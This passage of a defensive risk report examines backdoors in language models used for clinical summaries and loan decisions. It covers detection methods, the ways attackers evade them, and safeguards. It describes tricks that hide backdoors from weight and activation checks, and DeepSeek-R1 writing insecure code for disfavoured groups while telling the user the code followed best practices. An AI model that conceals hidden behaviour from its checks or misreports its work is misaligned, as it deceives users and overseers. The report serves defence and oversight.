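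The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of them in two ways. They also made a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 models in all. In 11 of the 12, the best method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten, out of about 72,600 words. One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, and a word related to whales ranked fourth. The one miss, which also had a subject as its trigger, was a model that criticised Elon Musk whenever he came up. Its highest-ranked word of criticism was 20th.

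A related method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by ranking words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a classical music word ranked second for the whale backdoor. But the same words also ranked highly in harmless models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking shows which topics the fine-tuning covered, so the tester still has to try each word to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

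Petrowitsch and colleagues had an easier detection task than a hospital would, because between 20% and 50% of their training examples were poisoned. If 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 notes were poisoned, the share would be 5%, and the bank's 60 altered decisions are 0.06% of its data. The largest changes in the weights would then probably reflect legitimate clinical or lending work. The hospital's payload is also an omission, so the method has no particular word to find. The nearest case in the study is a backdoor that made the model stop refusing harmful requests. In one of its two versions, the method ranked refusal words just as highly for a harmless model, so it had not detected the backdoor specifically.

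An attacker can also hide from this kind of comparison. When the researchers rearranged the whale model's internal units without changing its behaviour, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st. Methods that compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text still found it, but they failed when the training penalised any hint of whales on ordinary prompts. In one of these methods, the word fell from first to 8,582nd. No single method resisted both tricks, so a tester should use one of each kind. Rearranging the units requires only access to the finished weights, but adding the penalty requires control of the training. A model supplier has both, while a contractor who only writes summaries has neither.

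### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The exact base model isn't always available. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need only a public model they can assume is clean. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and train the clean model to reproduce them. The clean model learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts but doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. When both models process a prompt near the trigger, their activations differ sharply.

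The score for a prompt x adds up the difference over the model's layers:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations at each layer)

A score near zero means the two models' activations point in nearly the same direction, because their cosine similarity is then close to 1. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with a different theme for each group, and looked for themes with unusual scores.

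One of the backdoors tested fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. As a group, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored nearly three above. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have worked it out from those two groups. The method is promising for triggers based on meaning because related prompts stand out too. All eight backdoored models gave a signal. Prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal, but a tester would have to come across such prompts first.

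The hospital would have to choose its ordinary prompts carefully. If it used its own notes and many of them mentioned the trigger drug, the copy would learn the backdoor too and the difference would disappear. If it used general chat instead, any model fine-tuned on clinical notes might look unusual on all clinical material. Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar problem with a model trained to cheat on coding tests. They could not fully separate the hidden habit from the effect of training on coding. One option might be to use clinical notes that leave out a group of drugs and then test the model on prompts that mention those drugs, but the study did not try this.

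An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the activations normal. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, it fired on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. That is encouraging, but they tried it on only one backdoor, and all their models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each test also requires a short training run. The researchers caution that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

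### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to remove any possible backdoor. Das and colleagues tested two on the models they had biased about Biden, OpenAI and abortion. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggered inputs tend to cause sudden jumps. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a second, clean model beside it. When the suspect model gives its next word a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's word instead.

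The table shows results for the negative version of virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack on average. Das and colleagues used two formats for the poisoned answers, so each cell has two averages. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, the general exam.

| | Negativity, from 0 to 1 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.37 and 0.48 | 0.46 and 0.46 |
| After CROW | 0.39 and 0.44 | 0.40 and 0.33 |
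| With CleanGen | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.46 and 0.46 |

CROW therefore made the model worse at the exam and, on average, hardly reduced the bias. Its effect also varied widely between subjects. In the format that had produced the stronger bias, negativity about abortion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity about Biden rose from 0.49 to about 0.58. CROW did better against triggers made of inserted words, where the bias was already weaker. A hospital that ran CROW as a precaution could end up with a less capable model that still had its backdoor.

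CleanGen almost restored normal behaviour, but it requires keeping two models in memory, which doubles the computing overhead. In this test, the second model was the clean original that the attackers had started from. A hospital that fine-tunes a model wants it to differ from the original, and CleanGen might undo some of what the model learned from clean notes. It is also unclear how well CleanGen would handle an omission, where the harm comes from what the model leaves out.

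### Checking answers while the model is in use

Testing before use will not catch everything, so an organisation can also check a model's answers during use. Alber and colleagues developed a screen that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The screen flags an answer if it links a drug to a disease and the database has no such link. According to NYU Langone, the screen caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models in a simulation. It runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and can check any model because it needs only the text of the answer.

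NYU Langone gives no false alarm rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, a hospital generating 2,000 such answers a day would get about 100 false alarms, and staff might stop reading them. New drugs could cause more false alarms until someone adds them to the database.

The larger problem in the hospital case is that a screen for false statements would pass the Tarvexil summary, which omits a result but states nothing false. A program that looks up the patient's abnormal results and checks that each one appears in the summary would catch the omission, whatever the cause. Similarly, the bank can calculate repayments as a share of income and stop any recommended loan that exceeds a limit.

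Another check is to give the same case to a second model and send any case where they disagree to a person. CleanGen shows that this can work at the level of single words, although its second model was known to be clean. For whole answers, the second model only has to be free of the first one's backdoor. Two products built on the same downloaded model might share a backdoor, and so might two different models that the bank fine-tunes on the same altered files.

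Disagreements are common even between sound models, so the bank should look for patterns in them. Suppose two sound models would disagree on 8% of its 20,000 applications a year, or 1,600. At that rate, they would disagree on about three of the 40 Norbeck applications. If the first model has the backdoor and the second correctly refuses the unaffordable loans, they will disagree on at least 11 of the 40. A reviewer who reads the cases one by one could miss this, but counting the disagreements by dealer would make Norbeck stand out.

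### What each method needs

| Method | Training data | The model's weights | Another model | Can a customer of a hosted model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set and paired tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| SCOUT | Yes | No | A small temporary one | Only on data it supplies |
| Comparison with the base | No | Yes | The clean base model | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No | Yes | A clean public model | No |
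| CROW | No | Yes | No | No |
| CleanGen | No | Yes | A clean model | Usually not |
| Knowledge graph | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second opinion | No | No | One from another source | Yes |

A customer of a hosted model can therefore work mainly with its inputs and outputs. The customer can still run all the checks during use, as well as paired tests, which are the best match for a trigger made of an ordinary name. A customer who fine-tunes the model through the provider's service can also run SCOUT on their own data first, because the temporary model doesn't have to be the one they will use.

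Only the provider, or an outside tester with access to the weights, can make the other comparisons. The customer can ask which of these comparisons the provider has made and whether the tests included clinical or financial subjects. A provider can replace the model behind its service, so the hospital should keep its 20 notes and list of drugs and run the paired tests again whenever the version changes.

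## Estimating the risk of a particular deployment

A hospital or bank can use what it knows about triggers, data, training and testing to estimate how likely each step of an attack is to succeed if the earlier steps did. It can then multiply those chances together, and multiply the result by the harm a successful attack would cause, to get one estimate of the risk.

### The risk as a chain of steps

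For one possible attack on one deployment, the expected harm in a year is

R = P(try) × P(in) × P(forms) × P(survives) × P(unnoticed) × N × h

P(try) is the chance that someone tries to plant the backdoor. The other four are the chances that the poison gets into the training data, that the model learns the backdoor, that the backdoor still works after later training, and that nobody finds it before the model is deployed. N is the number of wrong outputs that people or software act on before someone stops the backdoor, and h is the average harm from each.

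The probability assigned to each step must be conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier ones. Someone who can slip 1,000 examples past a company's reviewers is probably more skilled than most attackers, and so more likely to build a backdoor that lasts.

A bank should calculate the risk separately for each route an attacker could take, then add the results. Some routes have fewer steps than others. For example, Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, Lazarus, needs no retraining, so it skips the steps that involve poisoned data, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

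### Why ranges are better than single figures

Errors grow when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the five probabilities could be up to three times too high or too low, and all five errors went the same way, the product could be wrong by a factor of up to 3⁵, or 243. Independent errors partly cancel, which reduces the factor to 3^√5, or about 12. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean somewhere between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 80.

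P(try) is the hardest factor to estimate, because experiments assume that someone has already decided to attack. The cost of an attack gives a rough clue. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone pays 200 to 500 people to present scripted symptoms at real appointments, so that false notes enter a hospital's records. They estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000 over 12 to 18 months, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent.

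P(unnoticed) is nearly as hard to estimate, because published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted. In *Malice in Agentland*, ordinary task scores didn't reveal the backdoored agents, and four off-the-shelf guardrail models did not reliably detect the poisoned data.

P(forms) is the easiest to estimate, since an organisation that trains its own model can poison a copy and see what happens.

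### Cases outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor in a medical or financial model in real use. In one large search, researchers in TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) says hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", but warns against taking this as a guarantee of safety.

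Reese and colleagues do list real attacks of other kinds. Attackers have uploaded models whose files run malicious code, and spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treats as spam. An intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. None of these cases is known to have involved a hidden trigger, but they make it harder to argue that P(try) is close to zero. The ByteDance case is most relevant to a bank worried about its own staff.

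Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are more alarmed in *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government. They say attacks of this type are already happening, and cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025 Pliny put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say this let users get around the model's safety guardrails.

This case is important because an outsider reached a major developer's model through the web. But the payload was compliance with forbidden requests, and users had to trigger it themselves. The case is weak evidence that someone could make a model misread a loan application, and it doesn't contradict the TrojAI search, which looked for coordinated attacks.

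### DeepSeek-R1 and political subjects

The best-known case of a deployed model that behaves as if it had a context-triggered backdoor also involves DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about the customer changed how secure the model's code was.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent each combination to each model five times, making 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. It correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 responses that a person had also scored.

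DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it.

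In one example involving payments, the customer was described as a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the code, used an insecure method and produced invalid PHP, but told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. Without the description of the customer, it wrote a secure version.

The 27.2% figure comes from 250 responses for one of the 121 descriptions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 33%. The evidence that political subjects matter is stronger than the evidence for the size of any one effect.

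The results don't prove that anyone planned this. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected the code it writes, much as training on poisonous fish recipes made GPT-4o hostile on the subject of fishing. The refusals are more likely to have been trained deliberately, because in some cases the model planned the whole answer in its written reasoning, then declined to give it.

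Reese and colleagues call accidental triggers "natural trojans" and found that models often develop them by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it as they would a planted backdoor.

The small size of the effect doesn't show whether someone intended it, either. Most planted backdoors work far more often than this, but a careful attacker might want a small effect. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack on a coding model in which the attackers keep the number of bugs within the normal range so that nobody notices.

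Records of AI incidents need the same caution. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classifies an earlier CrowdStrike experiment with DeepSeek as an AI incident because flawed code could lead to harm. Using the number of entries to estimate P(try) would therefore count experiments as attacks.

### What an absence of known cases can show

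Suppose that m separately trained models are in use, that a share r of them contain backdoors, and that each backdoor has a chance d of becoming public. The expected number of public cases is then m·r·d. If this were more than 3, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more cases. Seeing none therefore suggests that

r ≤ 3 / (m·d)

The next table applies this limit to invented values of m and d.

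| Separate models in use | Half of backdoors become public | 1% of backdoors become public |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At most 0.06% have one | At most 3% have one |
| 100 | At most 6% have one | No limit |

The clean record is reassuring if detection is good and there are many separate models, but if only 1% of backdoors are ever discovered, the same record is consistent with 300 backdoored models among 10,000. When thousands of organisations use the same 100 models, there are far fewer independent chances to find a backdoor, and the record may not limit the possible share of backdoored models at all.

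Backdoors are hard to detect in the models that matter here. Reese and colleagues say traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be abstract. Searches of public repositories also can't cover hosted models or the private models that banks train on their own files.

The clean record is also stronger evidence against obvious payloads, such as gibberish, than against ones that staff could easily miss, such as an omitted kidney result.

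### Two deployments

The first deployment is a hospital that uses a hosted frontier model to summarise notes, with a clinician reviewing each summary. The hospital does no fine-tuning, so an attacker has to plant the backdoor through the developer's training data. Each year the hospital summarises 100,000 notes with a poor kidney result, of which 100 mention Tarvexil. The backdoor omits the result from half of those 100 summaries, about the single-attempt rate in the file-path experiment. Clinicians catch half of the omissions, so they miss 25 results a year.

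The second is a lender that downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on loan files from an outside supplier, and lets it approve or refuse loans automatically. An employee of the supplier has a stake in Norbeck Machinery and changes some refusals to approvals. The lender gets 20,000 applications a year, including 12 from Norbeck customers who can't afford the loan. The backdoor works 95% of the time, so the lender makes about 11 bad loans a year.

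Each figure below is an assumption, given as a best guess followed by a range. Most draw on the evidence about access, training and testing, but P(try) is little more than a guess.

| | Hospital | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries this year | 1% (0.1–10%) | 2% (0.2–20%) |
| The poison gets in | 5% (0.5–20%) | 50% (20–80%) |
| The backdoor forms | 20% (5–50%) | 50% (20–90%) |
| It survives later training | 20% (5–50%) | 100% |
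| Nobody notices before use | 80% (50–95%) | 80% (50–95%) |
| Chance of a working backdoor in use | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 250 |
| Wrong outputs acted on if it is there | 25 | 11 |
| Expected wrong outputs acted on per year | 0.0004 | 0.044 |

The hospital's model is less likely to contain a backdoor, mainly because the attacker has to get data past a large company's filters and the backdoor then has to survive later training. The lender's attacker works for a firm whose files go straight into the final round of training.

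The lender's backdoor could still fail to form if the lender removes the trigger while preparing its loan files. Kühlem and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know how an insurer prepares its data could lose the trigger this way when the insurer removes duplicate records or drops a column.

The figure is 80% because, in each deployment, a random check of 500 cases has roughly a one-in-four chance of including an affected one, and a reviewer might not recognise it as an attack.

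At an average loss of $40,000 per bad loan, the lender's expected loss is about $1,800 a year, but a working backdoor would cost it $440,000. It needs both figures because a small lender might easily absorb a loss of $1,800 but not one of $440,000.

The hospital's chance of having a working backdoor ranges from 1 in 160 million, if every probability is at the low end of its range, to 1 in 210, if every probability is at the high end. The lender's chance ranges from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 7. These extremes are very unlikely, but the ranges overlap, so the lender's risk is probably, but not certainly, higher.

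### Changing one assumption at a time

With the best guesses, the lender can expect 110 times as many wrong outputs as the hospital. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that ratio.

| Change | Lender's risk divided by hospital's |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| An attack on the hospital's model is 10 times as likely | 11 |
| Poison gets into the hospital's model 20% of the time | 28 |
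| The hospital's backdoor survives 50% of the time | 44 |
| No clinician reviews the summaries | 55 |
| The trigger is the common drug instead of Tarvexil | 5.5 |
| An attack on the lender is a tenth as likely | 11 |
| Staff at the lender stop nine of every 10 bad loans | 11 |

None of these changes reverses the ranking. The common drug comes closest to reversing it because it appears in 20 times as many notes, though a backdoor with that trigger would be harder to form and easier to notice.

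The ranking would reverse if a missed kidney result were 110 times as bad as a bad loan, equivalent to a loss of about $4.4 million. That figure is too high if doctors usually find the problem at the next blood test, but not if many of the patients die.

A fixed limit on repayments as a share of income could block all 12 of the lender's unaffordable loans if the income figures are reliable.

The hospital's choice of model matters even more, because it changes several factors at once. Suppose the hospital replaces the hosted model with a free summariser from an unknown publisher. A publisher who wanted to plant the Tarvexil backdoor would control all the training, so the poison would certainly get in, the backdoor would probably form (say 90%), and no later training would weaken it. If the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time, the hospital would miss about 48 results a year. Its risk would then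 exceed the lender's if there were even a one-in-800 chance that the publisher had planted the backdoor. The lender's high ranking therefore comes from training on data that an outsider can alter and acting on the answers automatically, and has little to do with lending itself.

### Ordinary errors and tampered documents

Ordinary mistakes would do far more damage than either backdoor. If the hospital's model accidentally leaves out 2% of poor kidney results and clinicians catch half of those omissions, they miss 1,000 a year. The Tarvexil backdoor would add only about 25, even if it were certain to be in the model. If the lender's model approves 1% of applications by mistake, it makes 200 bad loans a year, compared with 11 from the backdoor. The DeepSeek results show the same pattern, since 19% of the code was vulnerable even when the prompt didn't mention Tibet.

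These totals don't show who is harmed. Among 100 Tarvexil patients with a poor kidney result, ordinary error would cause about one result to be missed, while the backdoor would cause 25 to be missed. Norbeck's bad loans could also multiply because someone profits from them, which doesn't happen with ordinary errors.

Attacks through documents need fewer steps because they don't involve training. When Wang and Saxena attacked trading agents, attempts to override the model's instructions worked 14% of the time. If the same rate applied here, one tampered application to the lender every three years would cause as many expected bad loans as the backdoor. For the hospital, where clinicians catch half of the omissions, one tampered document every 175 years would be enough to match the backdoor.

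The 14% comes from a different task, so the lender's real figure could be much higher or lower. But the thresholds are so low that document attacks are probably the larger risk for any organisation that lets outsiders supply text to the model. A hospital is less exposed if the model summarises only its own staff's notes, though referral letters and patients' messages come from outside.

### The argument that attackers have easier options

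People who rank backdoors as a low risk expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that works. Wang and Saxena estimate that writing a fake news item with a language model costs less than one cent.

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) makes a similar case for a different attack, which needs only a compromised browser or user account. It argues that backdoors are inflexible because the attacker can't change the payload after poisoning the data. This is a disadvantage for someone who wants to profit from this week's share prices, but it matters less to Norbeck, which wants the same decision every time.

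The paper also says that poisoning is very vulnerable to data cleaning. That seems too strong, since the fever backdoor still worked at least a quarter of the time after the SCOUT defence.

The easier methods also require an attacker to supply a new document for each loan, and each document is evidence that an investigator can find. Once planted, a backdoor needs no further action and leaves no suspicious text in the application. If banks become good at filtering documents, some attackers may turn to training data, so backdoors' low ranking could change even if they get no easier to plant.

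### Correlated failure

The opposing argument is that one backdoor can affect many institutions at once. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a compromised supplier of medical models could expose 50 to 200 institutions. Using the best guesses above, if 110 hospitals use the same model, their combined expected number of missed results equals the lender's expected number of bad loans.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. If each model has a 1 in 62,500 chance of containing a working backdoor, the expected number of exposed hospitals is the same whether 1,000 hospitals use separate models or share one. But a single backdoor in a shared model would expose all 1,000.

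| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any hospital is affected this year | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Missed results if it happens | Usually 25 | 25,000 |
| Expected missed results per year | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected harm is the same, but with separate models the unaffected hospitals can carry on as normal. With a shared model, all 1,000 hospitals have to stop using it at the same time, and each has to recheck a year of summaries. Banerjee and Aarne describe this kind of recovery in a fictional scenario, where developers find a backdoor in a popular coding model after nine months and can no longer trust any software updated in that time. A real recovery would involve the same difficulty of working out which past outputs were safe.

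A shared model is also a more valuable target, so an attack on it is more likely. Abtahi and colleagues cite the precedent of SolarWinds, a software company whose build process attackers compromised to reach thousands of its customers. That attack put malicious code into ordinary software, so it shows that attackers will work hard to reach a widely used supplier, but not that they could plant a working medical backdoor in a model.

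Sharing a model has some advantages for defenders. More people test a popular model, and a large developer can afford more security than a single hospital. Local fine-tuning may also weaken the backdoor in some hospitals and not others. But more users help only if they share what they find. Each hospital would see about 25 missed results from the backdoor over a year, too few to stand out from its 1,000 ordinary missed results. Abtahi and colleagues warn that contracts can prevent a hospital from investigating a supplier's model, and that suppliers have legal and commercial reasons to deny a problem.

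For a single hospital that uses a well-run hosted model, the low ranking is reasonable, because its expected loss from a backdoor is tiny compared with its expected loss from ordinary errors. A regulator or insurer has more reason to worry about the shared model. An insurer that covers 200 of the 1,000 hospitals could face claims for 5,000 missed results in the same year, and signing up more hospitals that use the same model would add to that loss instead of spreading the risk.

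## Choosing safeguards

A safeguard is easiest to justify if it also catches ordinary mistakes. The lender's expected loss from the backdoor was about $1,800 a year, so a safeguard that stops only backdoors is worth about that much, or $60,000 if every probability is at the high end of its range. The lender's 200 ordinary bad loans would cost about $8 million a year at the same average loss of $40,000. A check that prevents a tenth of them is worth about $800,000 a year and may stop the backdoor too.

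### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | What it makes harder for an attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data and weights came from | Getting poison in without leaving a trail | Little if staff keep them from the start, a lot to reconstruct |
| Limits on who can edit training data | Getting poison in at all | Slower corrections and a second person's time |
| Signed model versions | Swapping or altering a finished model | Very little |
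| Rollback to an earlier version | Keeping a backdoor in use after someone finds it | Storage, and retesting the old version |
| A second model from another source | Getting wrong answers past the organisation | A second fee, and staff time for disagreements |
| Human review | Getting people to act on wrong answers | Staff time on every case |
| Limits on what the model may do without approval | Causing a large loss | Slower decisions on cases above the limit |

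A hospital can use records of origin to see that a contractor wrote 1,000 of its training summaries, but not whether those summaries are trustworthy. The records are most useful once someone finds a problem in the contractor's work, because the hospital can then remove everything from that contractor and retrain the model.

Limiting who can edit the data doesn't help if the attacker is someone with permission. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that people who label medical data work without seeing each other's decisions. If two people label each note this way, an attacker would need an accomplice, but the hospital pays for every label twice. Assigning notes to contractors at random is cheaper and keeps any one contractor from collecting all the notes about a drug.

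The FDA also suggests hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. A hash only reveals changes made after it was computed, so if the loan officer had already changed the 60 Norbeck refusals, the false version would pass the check.

A publisher's signature lets a hospital check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, so the hospital could detect a copy with edited neurons. The signature cannot show that the model was free of backdoors when the publisher signed it.

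Rollback works only if an earlier version is clean. If a contractor's false summaries entered the training set two years ago and the hospital retrains every year, its last two models may both have the backdoor. The hospital should store each model with its training data so it knows how far back to go. It also needs a way to work without the model for a while, in case no version is clean.

A second model can share the first one's backdoor if both come from the same source. Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from several vendors alongside older versions of the current model, and looking for groups of patients for whom the outputs differ unusually often. Comparison with an older version would expose a backdoor that arrived with an update, but the outputs would also differ whenever medical practice changed. The researchers have not tested this arrangement or worked out what it would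 cost.

Limits on the model's actions don't depend on anyone spotting the attack. If the lender allowed at most $200,000 a year in automatic loans for purchases from any one dealer, Norbeck's customers could get two $80,000 loans before an officer had to approve the rest. The backdoor could then cost about $80,000 instead of $440,000. The officer would have up to 38 more Norbeck applications to read, plus those for honest dealers that reach the limit. Norbeck could get around the limit by trading under several names, unless the lender also checks who owns the accounts it pays.

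The hospital can give the model less to do. Ordinary software can copy abnormal results from the laboratory system into every summary, while the model writes the rest. Abtahi and colleagues give a similar example from orthodontics. A system called Dynasmile reduces video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, which makes an anatomically impossible measurement easy to detect, though a wrong but plausible one would still go undetected.

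### Reviewers who defer to the model

People who check a usually reliable system tend to start trusting it, a problem known as automation bias. A doctor who has read 50 good summaries has little reason to open the full notes for the next one.

According to the FDA draft, users may miss a change in a device's performance when the process is highly automated and people rarely intervene, or when the device makes a prediction and different staff see the patient later. The second situation could arise at the hospital even with a summary, if one doctor reads it and another sees the next blood test.

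The hospital could measure how many omissions its reviewing clinicians catch by giving them 100 old summaries, ten of which omit a poor kidney result, and counting how many of the ten they find. The earlier estimate assumed that they catch half, which left 25 missed Tarvexil results a year. If they catch only one in ten, the figure rises to 45.

Checking every summary against the full notes would fix this, but at two minutes each, 100,000 summaries a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Showing the doctor a list of abnormal results beside the summary takes much less work.

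At a bank, a loan officer can record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation. This removes the temptation to agree with the model, but it also loses most of the time the model would save, so it makes sense mainly for large loans. Using it on a random sample is less useful, because if officers decided 5% of the 20,000 applications this way, they would see about two of the 40 that name Norbeck. The officer should be someone who had no part in preparing the training data.

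### An order of priority for three buyers

| Priority | User of a hosted model | Organisation that fine-tunes | Organisation that downloads weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Limit what the model does without approval | Restrict and log edits to the training copy | Get the weights from the original developer and check the signature |
| Second | Check answers against source records | Limit what the model does without approval | Limit the model's actions and its network access |
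| Third | Run paired tests whenever the version changes | Have someone else prepare the test answers | Run paired tests and compare the model with its base |
| Fourth | Add a second model for costly decisions | Store each version with its training data | Keep an approved copy and a tested alternative |

Human review belongs beside all three lists wherever one wrong answer could do serious harm.

An organisation that uses a hosted model can't inspect its training, so it should spend first on safeguards for handling the model's answers. An organisation that fine-tunes a model benefits most from protecting its own fine-tuning data, because there may be no later training to weaken a backdoor.

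For downloaded weights, the choice of publisher matters most because the publisher controls all of the training. Restricting network access takes little effort. A model that writes summaries doesn't need to send email or contact unknown websites, and without that access it can't carry out a payload that steals data. The restriction doesn't stop a backdoor from altering the summary itself, for example by leaving out a kidney result.

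### What to ask a supplier

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed that a model can score well on benchmarks and still have a backdoor. A supplier's statement that it "found no backdoors" isn't much better evidence than a benchmark score unless the supplier can show that its method finds backdoors when they exist. The most convincing evidence would be a test in which someone planted backdoors in a similar model, using clinical or financial names as triggers, and the testers found most of the backdoors without knowing those names.

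| Supplier | What to ask for | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Who writes and checks the post-training data, and what tests for hidden triggers has the provider run? | An outside auditor's report on data controls, and test results that include planted backdoors |
| | Will customers get notice of a new version? | A contract with a notice period and a right to stay on the old version while testing |
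| Supplier of training data | Who created or changed each record? | A log with names and dates, and permission to compare records with the originals |
| Publisher of weights | What was the base model, and who trained it further on what data? | The exact base version, the training data or access for an auditor, and signed files |

Suppliers will refuse some of these requests to protect trade secrets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can sometimes inspect them instead. If the supplier refuses that too, the buyer should treat the question as unanswered and give the model less freedom to act.

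### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the main rules for these sectors requires a specific test for backdoors. The table compares Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the FDA draft, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, and the guidance the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators.

| Rules | Status | Do they name poisoning or backdoors? | Do they require a test for them? |
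|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | Data and model poisoning | No specific test |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Both | No |
| DORA | In application since January 2025 | Neither | No |
| US model-risk guidance | Current since April 2026, not enforceable | Neither | No |

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must include measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components "where appropriate", according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Poisoned pretrained components would include a downloaded model with a backdoor. The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a loan officer who has permission to edit the files.

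The article was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Neither invented case is certain to count as high-risk. The credit category concerns individuals, so a loan to a company may fall outside it, and a program that summarises notes may not be a medical device.

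In the Karolinska Institutet interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi expects the act's requirements for logging, monitoring and incident reports to make problems easier to detect, but thinks preventing poisoning will remain harder.

The FDA draft, from January 2025, lists data poisoning as a risk and mentions attackers who "embed backdoors during training". The security tests it recommends include fuzz testing, which feeds a device malformed input, and penetration testing, which tries to break into it. Neither is likely to reveal the Tarvexil backdoor, because a note that mentions a drug is normal input and nobody has to break in. The draft's general advice to use dataset version control and to take test data from different sites than the training data would help more. Using different sites keeps one hospital's altered answers from becoming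 the standard for judging the model.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions that FDA reviewers are already asking about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. A device maker may therefore need a good answer before the guidance is final.

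DORA requires banks and insurers in the EU to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers. Most must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and these tests can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. A bank could add paired tests, but DORA doesn't require them. DORA's rules on contracts may help more, because they give a bank the right to inspect and audit suppliers that support its critical functions, and require the bank to have a plan for leaving them. A bank that downloads free weights from a stranger probably has no such contract.

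The US bank guidance replaced a 2011 version and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems. It therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications as rows in a table, but not the language model in the Norbeck case. Its advice to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes would still help in that case if the bank grouped defaults by dealer.

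### How privacy law can hide a pattern

One missing kidney result looks like a mistake. Someone has to compare many patients' records to see that such mistakes occur with a particular drug. Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large searches for unusual patterns in identifiable records because they fear breaking privacy law.

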